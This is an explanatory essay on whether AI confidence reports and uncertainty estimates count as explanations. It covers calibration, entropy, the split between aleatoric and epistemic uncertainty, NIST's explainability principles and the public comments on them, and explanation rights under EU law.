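# Whether explanations of model uncertainty count as explanations: confidence reporting in explainable AI

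## Confidence, calibration and explanation: the basic ideas

Explainable artificial intelligence (explainable AI) is the branch of computer science that develops ways to give people reasons for what an AI system does. Uncertainty quantification, a neighbouring branch with roots in statistics and information theory, develops ways to estimate how likely a system's outputs are to be wrong. *Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 46 papers, found that researchers at first pursued the two largely separately and that the work converged between 2023 and 2025. An AI system can now report how confident it is in an output, and newer methods produce reasons for that confidence or the lack of it. Researchers disagree about whether either counts as an explanation.

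A dermatologist photographs a mole and runs the picture through an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories. The program returns "malignant, 70%". That figure is a *confidence report*, the system's estimate, in numbers or words, of how likely its output is to be correct. The dermatologist might also want an *explanation of the prediction*, for example that the mole's ragged border raised the score for malignancy. An *explanation of the uncertainty* would give the reason the confidence is only 70%, perhaps that glare from the flash hides part of the lesion. The *uncertainty of an explanation* is how much the explanation based on the ragged border would change with another random seed, another sample or an equally good model.

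The last two are easy to confuse, but they serve different needs. In *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) point out that people who learn why a system is uncertain can understand its limits and act to reduce the uncertainty, whereas people who learn how uncertain an explanation is can judge how much to rely on it. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a complicated one's behaviour around a single input, can produce unstable explanations. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) recounts a finding by Slack and colleagues that LIME's ranking of important features changes with the random noise in the procedure and the number of samples. A dermatologist could therefore run LIME twice on one mole and see "border" at the top the first time and "colour" the second, while the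 classifier's confidence stayed at 70%.

In *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026) add the human reader as a further source of uncertainty. Their review of 92 papers covers uncertainty in the data, the model, the explanation method and the person making the decision, and they found that researchers had mostly studied each in isolation.

### Where the 70% comes from

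A neural network that classifies images ends by computing one raw score per category. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, giving positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers obey the rules of probability, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) stresses that nothing in the calculation guarantees that they match how often the network is right. Two common refinements average over several predictions. The first is an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task so that their disagreements become visible. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021) rate ensembles of deep networks among the best-performing methods but also among the most computationally demanding. The second, dropout sampling, requires less computation. It runs the same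 image through a single network many times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. *MelanomaNet* (2025), which describes a working skin-lesion classifier, uses ten such passes and flags a case for clinical review when the resulting uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

A confidence score depends on the method used to compute it. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) compared five methods on skin lesions, including ensembles and dropout sampling. The methods largely agreed on which lesions were hard, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.91 in their case-by-case uncertainty. They differed more in how well their stated probabilities matched the observed accuracy, and ensembles were clearly the best on this measure.

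### Calibration

That match between stated confidence and observed accuracy is called calibration. Formally, a classifier is calibrated if, for every confidence level *c*,

P(the answer is correct | stated confidence = *c*) = *c*.

*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates the condition with ten inputs that all receive 70% confidence. The table below adapts that example to the dermatologist's case and adds a third classifier.

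| Ten lesions, each reported at 70% | Correct answers | Observed accuracy | At this level the classifier is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 7 of 10 | 70% | calibrated |
| Classifier B | 4 of 10 | 40% | overconfident |
| Classifier C | 10 of 10 | 100% | underconfident |

Ten cases can illustrate calibration but are far too few to test it. A classifier whose answers at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time would get exactly seven out of ten right only about 27% of the time, and would do as badly as Classifier B about one time in twenty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) accordingly treats calibration as measurable only over a whole dataset. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Brom and Weigang (2026) warn in *Confidence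 Is Not a Promise* that the result depends on how the bins are drawn and is too high when bins hold few items.

They also conclude that calibration is a property of groups of predictions, which is the point that matters most for the dermatologist. She can expect about seven in ten of the lesions reported at 70% to turn out as predicted, but calibration doesn't show whether this mole is one of them.

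Findings on how well neural networks are calibrated have changed over time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of that period were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that adjusting a single parameter after training corrected much of the problem on most datasets. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, and concluded that architecture is a major factor. Knowing that a system is a neural network is therefore little guide to its calibration, which has to be measured.

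Confidence scores can affect medical care. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes a radiologist who sees 90% confidence on a malignant lesion and scrutinizes the case less in follow-up. It also notes that the standard definition of calibration assumes each image has one correct label, and argues that when experts disagree about a lesion, the target should be the share of experts who would choose each label. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A predictor that gives every patient the average rate of disease is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help identify which patients are more likely to have the disease.

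### Entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

It often helps to have one number for how unsure a prediction is, whichever answer it favours. Predictive entropy is the most common choice. It measures how spread out the probabilities are over the possible answers:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the answers and the result is in bits. For a 50/50 split, each answer contributes 0.5 × 1, so the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. For 90/10 the contributions are 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.137 and 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332, which makes 0.469 bits. The dermatologist's 70/30 comes to 0.881 bits, much closer to a coin toss than the figure "70%" might suggest. When one answer has all the probability, the entropy is zero.

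Researchers commonly divide this total into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Sokol and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin. Past tosses cannot reveal how it will land next, but each toss improves the estimate of whether it is biased. In medicine, according to Bhatt and colleagues, an unreliable test produces aleatoric uncertainty, and a training set with few young patients produces epistemic uncertainty about young patients.

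One way to compute the split is with an ensemble of models. The total uncertainty is the entropy of their averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average of their individual entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference. Suppose ten networks each give the mole a 70% probability of being malignant. The average is 70% and the total is 0.881 bits, all of it aleatoric. If seven networks instead return 100% and three return 0%, the average and total are the same, but each network's own entropy is zero, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. The dermatologist would see the same confidence report in both cases. A different kind of test might help in the first case, but in the second the problem is that the models completely disagree about this kind of mole.

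The division is less clear than the formula suggests. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces the formula's popularity to work by Gal and colleagues and shows that researchers have used each word for several incompatible quantities. In particular, the average of the members' entropies only estimates the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and the estimate can be poor. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the two usual definitions can contradict each other. It gives a case in which the formula classes all the uncertainty as epistemic, yet no amount of ordinary training data reduces it, while a single observation from a different source removes it entirely. Results also depend on the type of model. Sokol and colleagues give the example of a point far from any training data, which a linear classifier labels with high certainty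 but a more flexible classifier does not. An "epistemic" score is therefore best read as a measure of disagreement among the particular models in use, and only cautiously as a prediction of how much uncertainty more data would remove.

### What explanation methods produce

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), broadly defines an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". It distinguishes self-interpretable models from post-hoc explanations. A person can read a self-interpretable model directly. In a short decision tree, for example, the path through the branches for this mole is the explanation. Nobody can read a network with millions of parameters that way, so people use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate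 procedure, often separate software, produces an account of the model. Many post-hoc methods need no access to the model's internals, only the ability to submit inputs and record the outputs.

Most of the post-hoc methods that matter here are forms of feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to some quantity the model computed. Shapley values are a standard way to set the scores. They come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players according to what each player adds, on average, over all the orders in which the team could assemble. In explainable AI the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. A simple case with two features shows the arithmetic. Suppose the classifier's prediction depends on which features of the mole it has, with the missing ones averaged out, as follows:

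| Features available | Probability of "malignant" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 0.722 bits |
| Colour only | 30% | 0.881 bits |
| Border only | 50% | 1.000 bits |
| Both | 70% | 0.881 bits |

Border adds 30 percentage points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after colour, so its Shapley value is 35. Colour adds 10 or 20, so its value is 15. Together they account for the full rise from 20% to 70%.

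Applying the same procedure to the entropy column gives uncertainty attribution, which is feature attribution applied to the model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. Border scores 0.139 bits and colour 0.020. Colour accounts for almost a third of the rise in the prediction but only about an eighth of the rise in uncertainty, because adding it to border moves the prediction away from an even split.

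Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, give a starker example. They imagine an outcome drawn from a bell curve, where one feature sets the centre and another sets the width. An ordinary attribution, which explains only the prediction, gives all the credit to the first feature. The second scores zero, though it alone determines how far off the prediction is likely to be. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) makes the general point that each choice of "winnings" answers a different question.

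Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation reflects what the model computed. An attribution can be persuasive without being faithful. Phillips and colleagues call this property explanation accuracy and distinguish it from the correctness of the model's decision. One common test deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model's output falls faster than when features are deleted at random.

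Brom and Weigang ran this test on models that choose among options described in text, using an explanation method that ranks words by how much the probability drops when each is removed. The model assigned a Portuguese request about the time difference between California and New York to an appropriate category with a probability of 0.997, and one word accounted for nearly all of that. It categorized another Portuguese request, for calendar notifications, with a probability of 0.9999, but removing any one word changed nothing because several words carried the same evidence. The method worked well for the first request and failed for the second, and a reader could not have told this from the probabilities, which were both above 99%.

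### The dispute

Löfström and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on what an uncertainty-aware explanation is. For instance, it is unclear whether a chart of a feature's value and its variance is an explanation or just a descriptive statistic. There are three positions on this question.

One position is that a confidence report is itself an explanation. *Explainability through uncertainty* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024) presents uncertainty estimation as an explainable AI technique that explains individual predictions, and *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls epistemic uncertainty in itself "a new form of explanation". A second position is that a confidence report is not an explanation but is useful alongside one. Bhatt and colleagues take this view, reserving explainability for the reasons behind a model's behaviour and describing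 uncertainty as a complementary form of transparency. The third position is that only the reasons for the uncertainty explain anything. Its methods come from work such as that of Watson and colleagues and *Getting a CLUE* (2020), which looks for changes to the input that would make a model less uncertain.

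## What explainability frameworks require of confidence reporting

Official bodies that ask for explainable AI have to decide what counts as an explanation, and some also set conditions on a system's confidence. The NIST report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which is a proposal and not a regulation, does both. Phillips and colleagues accept that some AI systems need no explanations, and their principles are for systems that people intend or require to be explainable. They attribute the demand for explainable AI partly to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which require organisations to tell people about the reasoning behind decisions.

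### What NIST accepts as an explanation

NIST deliberately defines an explanation broadly, as any evidence about a system's output or process. An output can be a decision, a list of recommendations or an action such as steering a car. A process includes the system's design, its documentation and the data behind it. Phillips and colleagues count very brief messages as explanations, such as a notice that a system has slowed down because of overheating. They even allow for alarms, since a siren of a particular pitch could indicate that a system's status needs attention. By this standard, a reported confidence of "70%" might well be evidence related to an output, and one side of the dispute bases its argument on that.

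The first of the four principles, Explanation, requires a system to deliver or contain evidence or reasons of this kind. It sets no standard of quality, so even a false or incomprehensible explanation satisfies it. The second, Meaningful, requires the intended audience to understand the explanation, and the third, Explanation Accuracy, requires the explanation to be faithful. These two requirements can conflict. A full technical account of the dermatologist's classifier might be accurate but useless to her patient, while a clear one-line summary might leave out most of what the classifier computed.

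NIST published a draft in August 2020 and invited comments. Its index lists 54 submissions from companies, agencies, academics and private individuals. The first principle became less demanding between the draft and the final report of September 2021. The draft called for evidence or reasons "for all outputs", according to an extract in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* (2020), while the final wording is "for outputs and/or processes". A manual on how engineers built and trained the classifier would now satisfy the principle, even if it gave the dermatologist no reason for the result on this mole.

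### The apple and the blurred bird

The fourth principle, Knowledge Limits, introduces confidence. A system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. Phillips and colleagues illustrate both requirements with a program that identifies bird species. When given a picture of an apple, which is outside its domain, the program replies that it can't find a bird and so can't answer. They describe this reply as "both an answer and an explanation". When given a blurred picture of a bird, the program's confidence in the most likely species falls below "an internal confidence threshold", so it replies that it found a bird but that "the image quality is too low to identify it".

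Neither reply includes a confidence report. The second gives a reason for the uncertainty, but the threshold could not have produced that reason, because a score below a threshold shows only that the program's confidence is low. To attribute the low score to blur, the program would need another procedure, perhaps a separate check of sharpness, and even then the blur might not be what lowered the score. Phillips and colleagues describe no such procedure, so their best-known example of a system reporting its limits assumes a working explanation of uncertainty, which is much harder to build than a threshold.

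It is also unclear whether the principle requires systems to withhold answers or to warn people. In the formal statement, a system "only operates" when it meets the two conditions. In the longer discussion, systems "identify" the cases they can't handle and declare their limits. The report's conclusion requires only that a system "expresses its knowledge limits". Hadjimichael (2020), in *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments*, written for a non-profit that does research for the US government, noticed the same mismatch in the draft and asked NIST to reconcile the two versions, but both are still in the final text.

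The principle calls for a confidence report only if it is about warning people, not if it is about withholding answers. If the classifier's threshold is 80% and a mole scores 70%, a rule about withholding gives the dermatologist no answer, while a rule about warning lets her see "malignant, 70%" with a note that the result is unreliable.

### From "or" to "and"

The 2020 draft treated the two conditions as alternatives, so a system could operate under the conditions "for which it was designed or when" it was sufficiently confident. The final version changed "or" to "and". The table applies a literal reading of each wording to the bird program.

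| Picture | Within the design? | Confident? | Draft ("or") | Final ("and") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a robin | Yes | Yes | Answer | Answer |
| Blurred bird | Yes | No | Answer | No answer |
| Apple that scores 99% as a robin | No | Yes | Answer | No answer |
| Apple with low scores for every species | No | No | No answer | No answer |

The draft wording allowed an answer in NIST's own example of the blurred bird. It also allowed the most dangerous case, a confident answer to a question the system was never meant to handle. NIST probably didn't intend this. *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'*, a Nextgov news report on the draft, quotes a caveat that a system with insufficient confidence "should not supply a decision to the user", which already implies the stricter rule.

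Tsuei (2020), a graduate student working on uncertainty in robotics and an employee of the aerospace company Northrop Grumman, asked NIST for the change to "and", especially for safety-critical systems. She noted that machine learning theory assumes that the cases a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. A system may happen to do well on other data, but she argued that it then needs extra testing, just as an aircraft does when its builders use off-the-shelf parts in ways the manufacturers didn't plan for. Phillips and colleagues thank the commenters collectively and give no reason for the new wording, so it is unknown whether her comment influenced it.

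### A threshold without calibration

Phillips and colleagues don't discuss how a system should compute its confidence, how high the threshold should be or whether users should see either number. They also don't ask for calibration. If "sufficient confidence" means only a score above a threshold, an overconfident system can comply with the principle and still be wrong much of the time.

Tsuei had warned NIST about this and urged it to consider uncertainty quantification. She cited a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues in which, by her account, only 60% of the classifications a modern network made with 90% confidence were correct. If 1,000 photographs all scored 90% and the threshold were 90%, a calibrated program would identify about 900 of the birds correctly and the network she describes about 600, but the principle would allow both to answer every time. Minderer and colleagues found that later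 image classifiers are often better calibrated, but the principle doesn't require anyone to check calibration.

The report's statement that systems should recognise cases in which "their answers are not reliable" does point to a stricter standard, because nobody can identify those cases without measuring how often the answers above the threshold are right. This standard is still weaker than calibration. If answers that score 99% or more are right 90% of the time, a designer who wants 90% accuracy can get it by setting the threshold at 99%, even though the scores are too high. This works as long as the user sees only the answer, but if the system also displays "99%", it gives the user a false figure.

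Phillips and colleagues also do not discuss how to test a system against the fourth principle, knowledge limits, on which they know of only "limited work". For the second principle, they review experiments in which people try to predict a model's output, and for the third, experiments that delete the pixels an explanation ranks as important. The omission fits the project's tentative spirit. When the draft came out, Phillips said in a NIST press release, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability".

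Some commenters thought more work on knowledge limits existed than NIST recognised. The Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, replied that researchers had long studied the subject under other names. It listed uncertainty quantification, the detection of inputs unlike the training data and several other subfields, and drafted a replacement passage with references, which NIST did not adopt. Tsuei's short letter supports the institute's objection, as it cites four relevant papers from 2016 to 2018.

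### Whether the fourth principle concerns explanation at all

The caption to the report's diagram of the four principles calls the last three "fundamental properties" of explanations. That fits Meaningful and Explanation Accuracy, since an explanation can be clear or accurate, but not Knowledge Limits, which governs when a system should operate. A classifier that gives no explanations could satisfy it. Hadjimichael objected that the principle is "not truly a property of an explanation" and in effect requires a system to police its own use. Elsewhere Phillips and colleagues mention explanations that describe a system's knowledge limits. That would bring the principle closer to the other three, but describing the limits in an explanation still doesn't make them a property of it.

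Hadjimichael also doubted that the principle was feasible or useful. A model trained only to tell bird species apart has no category for "not a bird", so it will classify any picture as a bird. This is because the softmax function, which converts the model's raw scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between the scores. Suppose a model covers three species and gives a photograph of a bird raw scores of 6, 1 and 1. Softmax assigns the first species a probability of 98.7%. If a photograph of an apple then scores −4, −9 and −9, all low, the first species still gets 98.7%, because the differences are the same.

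In the other case he considers, every species gets a low probability. He concludes that the principle adds nothing, because the user can already see that the answer is unreliable. He suggests a rule that people should operate a system only under the conditions its designers intended, which would move the duty from the system to its operator.

His first point shows that a classifier's own probabilities can't be relied on to catch the apple, but a designer could add a separate check using one of the methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs cited in Tsuei's letter. The second point depends on calibration, because low probabilities warn the user only if they are low when the system is likely to be wrong. Even then, they don't show whether the input is an apple or a blurred bird.

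The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, called the principle "perhaps the most important" in the draft. But the institute held that a probability alone should not satisfy the principle, because a single number blends several kinds of uncertainty. A case may be hard because it lies on the border between two familiar categories, or because it resembles nothing in the training data. The institute wanted systems to report both their uncertainty and the limits of their competence.

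Boggs (2020), writing for the technology contractor Leidos, thought that NIST's blurred photograph of a bird was the wrong example of a knowledge limit. He called it an information limit, because the photograph doesn't contain enough information for anyone to name the bird. His example of a knowledge limit was a sharp photograph of a species that the program had never learned. This distinction is close to the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, observed that NIST cited no literature for its two categories. They also asked whether an explanation should include the uncertainty of the output. The final report keeps the blurred bird and the two categories, adds no citation for the categories and doesn't answer Haga and Vickers's question.

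### The amendment NIST did not adopt

Hyatt (2020) made the most precise proposal about confidence. He objected that the draft left no room for a system that gives an uncertain but useful answer. He wrote that it might be useful to know that prediction A has a 50% chance of being right, B 25% and five others 5% each, particularly when a person has to weigh risks. He proposed that a system should either operate only when sufficiently confident or produce a "well-calibrated uncertainty estimate". For the blurred bird, the program could list a few possible species with their probabilities and rule out the rest.

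This would have suited the dermatologist, who can act on a calibrated 70% by ordering a biopsy but can do little if the system gives no answer. Hyatt added that the estimate should itself meet all four principles, a requirement that does not appear in the final report. Taken literally, it would require the system to give evidence or reasons for the estimate, and so to explain the uncertainty. It would also create a regress, because under the fourth principle the system would have to be sufficiently confident in its estimate of its own confidence.

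IEEE (2020), the engineers' professional association, wanted to replace the abstract principles with a list of things a system should be able to explain. For outputs, the list includes accuracy, confidence and uncertainty. IEEE also proposed five types of explanation, including a "rationale explanation", which gives the reasons for a decision, and a "safety explanation", which gives evidence that the system is accurate and reliable. This makes information about performance a type of explanation, separate from reasons. Phillips and colleagues summarize similarly broad guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, in which an explanation can cover the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data, and the steps designers took to make the system fair and safe.

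IEEE described the goal of explainability as calibrating people's trust, and Haga and Vickers made much the same point. Trust is calibrated in this sense when people rely on a system only as far as it is reliable. Well-calibrated probabilities don't guarantee calibrated trust, because users could ignore them.

### European Union law

Unlike NIST's principles, the EU's AI Act of 2024 is legally binding. Many of its obligations concern high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometric identification. A system can also be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. A skin-lesion classifier sold as a medical device would normally belong to this second group.

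Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act cover transparency, human oversight and accuracy in high-risk systems. As of December 2026, they do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

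The amending law does not change the wording of the three articles, but it allows the European Commission to limit their application to Annex I systems where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases, so the rules for a medical classifier could still change before they take effect. The legislators' summary of the risks that the high-risk requirements address includes unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and a lack of transparency. Misleading confidence scores could fall under any of these risks, but the summary doesn't mention them.

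Article 86 is the part of the Act that deals most directly with explanation. Its text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most Annex III systems. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the "main elements of the decision taken" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't extend to systems that are high-risk only under Annex I, so it would not normally help the dermatologist's patient.

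It is uncertain whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, and the current text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. On that basis, the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

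The GDPR gives people a right of access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. According to AlgoSoc, Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, took this to include the method of calculating an output and "the reasons for a certain result". The opinion does not bind the Court, but it supports reading the right of access as a right to reasons. The law firm White & Case noted in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the changes to the AI Act became law in July 2026.

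### How the requirements compare

The two EU provisions on explanation require reasons but don't mention confidence. NIST's principles require a system to have confidence in its output, but don't require it to report that confidence. Only Hyatt's rejected amendment calls for calibrated estimates.

| Rule or proposal | Are reasons required? | Is confidence required for each output? | Is calibration required? | How is confidence classed? |
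|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's final principles | Yes, for outputs or processes | No, but the system needs enough of it to operate | No | As a condition for operating |
| Hyatt's amendment | Yes | Yes, when the system answers without sufficient confidence | Yes | As something that itself needs explaining |
| Future of Life Institute's proposal | Yes | Yes, and more than a single probability | Not specified | As part of declaring knowledge limits |
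| IEEE's proposal | Yes | The system must be able to provide it | Not specified | As something a system explains about its output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, at the affected person's request | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not addressed |
| GDPR right of access, as Pikamäe reads it | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not addressed |

Article 86 may still indirectly require disclosure of some confidence figures. Suppose a lender refuses every applicant whose predicted risk of default is above 50%, and one applicant scores 51%. The score and the cut-off are arguably main elements of the decision, so the lender might have to disclose them. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The applicant would have some grounds for a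 challenge if she knew she had exceeded the cut-off by only one percentage point. She would have stronger grounds if she also knew how often applicants with that score default and which facts about her had raised her score.

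## The case that a confidence report is an explanation

A dermatologist who reads "malignant, 70%" knows more about the result than one who reads only "malignant". People who regard a confidence report as an explanation think explanations provide this kind of knowledge. They can appeal to NIST's broad definition of an explanation, research on what users ask about AI systems, and what uncertainty reveals about a model's training.

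### The argument from NIST's definition

Under NIST's definition, any evidence or support related to a system's output is an explanation. A calibrated confidence report easily qualifies, because it is evidence of how likely the output is to be correct. Suppose a classifier labels 100 moles malignant, 40 of them with 95% confidence and 60 with 70%. If it is calibrated, about 38 of the 40 and 42 of the 60 are malignant, or 80 in all. A dermatologist who saw only the label should expect it to be right 80% of the time. Once she sees the confidence, she should raise that estimate to 95% or lower it to 70%.

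Phillips and colleagues also count "Tornado Warning", in the US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", as a simple explanation, although it omits why forecasters issued the warning. If that is an explanation, it is hard to see why a confidence report such as "70%" would not be one.

But many other things qualify too. The classifier's accuracy on test images is evidence about its outputs, even though it is the same for every mole. Phillips and colleagues seem willing to accept this, since they count a model card, a document of prepared information about a model, as an explanation. Requiring the evidence to concern the individual case would narrow the definition, but it would still include a biopsy, which would not normally be called an explanation of the classifier's output. Requiring the evidence to come from the system would exclude the biopsy but still include the agreement of a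 second classifier built into the same product.

| Item | Evidence about the output? | Specific to this mole? | From the system? | A reason the classifier chose "malignant"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | Yes | No | Yes, in its documentation | No |
| Biopsy result | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agreement of a second, built-in classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidence report of 70% | Yes, if calibrated | Yes | Yes | No |
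| Feature attribution that names the border | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if faithful |

A supporter might accept the second classifier, because an ensemble's confidence already summarises how much its members agree. But the confidence report gives the dermatologist a reason to believe the label, not the reason the classifier produced it. The philosopher Carl Hempel distinguished these as answers to two kinds of why-question.

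### Explaining why a system withholds an answer

NIST's examples better support a more modest claim. "Tornado Warning" explains the instruction to take action, not the weather. The bird program's reply to an image of an apple, which NIST also counts as an explanation, explains why the program named no species. The reply contains no confidence figure, so it only weakly supports the view that such figures explain anything.

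A confidence score could also serve as an explanation. If a classifier withholds every answer with confidence below 80%, and its confidence in its answer about a mole is 70%, the score explains why it withheld that answer. The explanation is completely faithful because the rule used that number.

Thuy and Benoit use uncertainty this way in a framework for classification with rejection, in which a person takes over the cases where the model's uncertainty is high. Suppose a classifier gets 85 of 100 lesions right, and its 20 most uncertain predictions include 10 of its 15 errors. If a dermatologist takes over those 20 cases, the classifier makes only 5 errors in the remaining 80, which raises its accuracy from 85% to about 94%. The dermatologist also knows that she received these cases because the classifier's uncertainty about them was high.

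Thuy and Benoit are concerned that neural networks tend to be overconfident. They worry most about distribution shift, where the data a model receives in use come to differ from its training data and its performance gets worse without any visible sign. This might happen when a clinic buys a new camera. Uncertainty estimates can warn users when to distrust the output, but researchers had not explicitly linked methods for producing them to explainable AI. The link could matter in practice because, as Förster and colleagues observe, researchers often treat uncertainty estimates as technical properties of a model rather than as information for its users.

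There is good reason to show people confidence estimates, but that doesn't settle whether the estimates are explanations. Classification with rejection only partly supports calling them that. Suppose a classifier labels a mole "malignant" with 95% confidence and sends another, which scores 70%, to a dermatologist. The scores explain why the classifier answered in the first case and not the second. They don't explain why it chose "malignant" over "benign" for the first mole, or why it was unsure about the second.

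### The argument from what users ask

If explanations are meant to help people understand AI systems, and people ask how certain a system is, then an answer to that question might also count as an explanation.

In 2009 the computer scientists Lim and Dey studied what people want to know about context-aware applications, which are programs that adapt to circumstances such as the user's location. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) describes how Lim and Dey crowdsourced questions and sorted them into types. Some types concerned the application's inputs and outputs. Another group, about how the application works, contained "why", "why not", "how", "what if" and "what else". Lim and Dey put certainty and control in a separate group, which they called non-functional. They later built a toolkit that automatically generates eight types of explanation, including one for certainty.

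Liao and colleagues compiled a similar list for machine learning, which they call a question bank. It has nine categories. Six come from a review of existing explanation techniques:

- how the system works overall;
- why it made a prediction;
- why it didn't make a different one;
- what it would predict if the input changed;
- what changes would produce a different prediction;
- what changes would leave the prediction the same.

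The other three are input, output and performance. Liao and colleagues describe these as descriptive information that could make a model more transparent.

They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, most of whom worked on different AI products, and extracted 170 questions that users might ask. The nine categories covered 124 of them. Of the other 46, Liao and colleagues set aside 22 as too specific to one product, such as a request for an article's summary.

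Both lists put something close to confidence alongside "why", but they are weaker evidence than they seem. They are not independent, because Liao and colleagues based the three descriptive categories partly on Lim and Dey's work. Liao and colleagues also chose those categories before the interviews, after defining explainability broadly as everything that makes a model transparent and understandable. Performance is on the list mostly because of that definition, so the argument still depends on how explainability is defined. Performance can also mean the accuracy of the whole system, so the category doesn't show that people want a figure for each output.

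Liao and colleagues did not ask users directly either. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) points out that their interviews drew on the practitioners' past experience of user needs, not on direct use of an AI system. It found only a few papers that had used the question bank to study users' needs empirically.

The interviews give mixed support. One practitioner expected users of a sales inventory tool to want to focus on cases where the prediction was likely to be wrong, which a confidence report is meant to identify. Another, who designed a clinical tool, thought doctors wanted more discussion of the output and less of how the system reached it. A third, who worked on supply chains, noted that people expect others to admit when they are unsure, but added that nobody does so in percentages and called a figure such as 67% confidence "a stupid and hard to use metric".

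The same practitioner explained why users of the supply-chain tool need reasons. If bad weather will delay a shipment, they can do nothing, but if the cause is minor, a quick phone call might solve the problem. The tool could report "late, 70%" in both cases.

Whether a confidence report is an explanation depends largely on whether every explanation has to answer a "why" question. Liao and colleagues quote a definition by Tim Miller, a computer scientist who has reviewed social science research on explanation. He calls an explanation "an answer to a (why-) question", and the brackets leave open whether other kinds of question count. If they do, "70%" is an explanation because it answers the question "How sure are you?" *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar approach, matching typical user questions with techniques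 so that designers can choose an explanation by the question it answers.

Still, the definition needs some limit, because a summary of an article can answer a user's question without explaining the AI system that wrote it. A supporter could require the question to be about the system. That would exclude the summary and still count an answer to "How sure are you?" as an explanation, but it would also count an answer to "How accurate are you on test images?" This argument is therefore as permissive as the one from NIST's definition.

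### The argument from epistemic uncertainty

Zhu and colleagues make a more specific argument, based on what epistemic uncertainty reveals about the model. They claim that high epistemic uncertainty results either from a lack of training or from an input unlike the training data. In such cases they would withhold the usual explanations, which describe a model that has learned little about such inputs. They would instead give the uncertainty as the explanation: "This prediction has been made because the model lacks training".

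They build a procedure around this idea:

1. If epistemic uncertainty is high, reject the usual explanation and tell the user that the model lacks training.
2. If epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, show a counterfactual explanation, which is a similar case with a different label.
3. If both are low, show a feature attribution.

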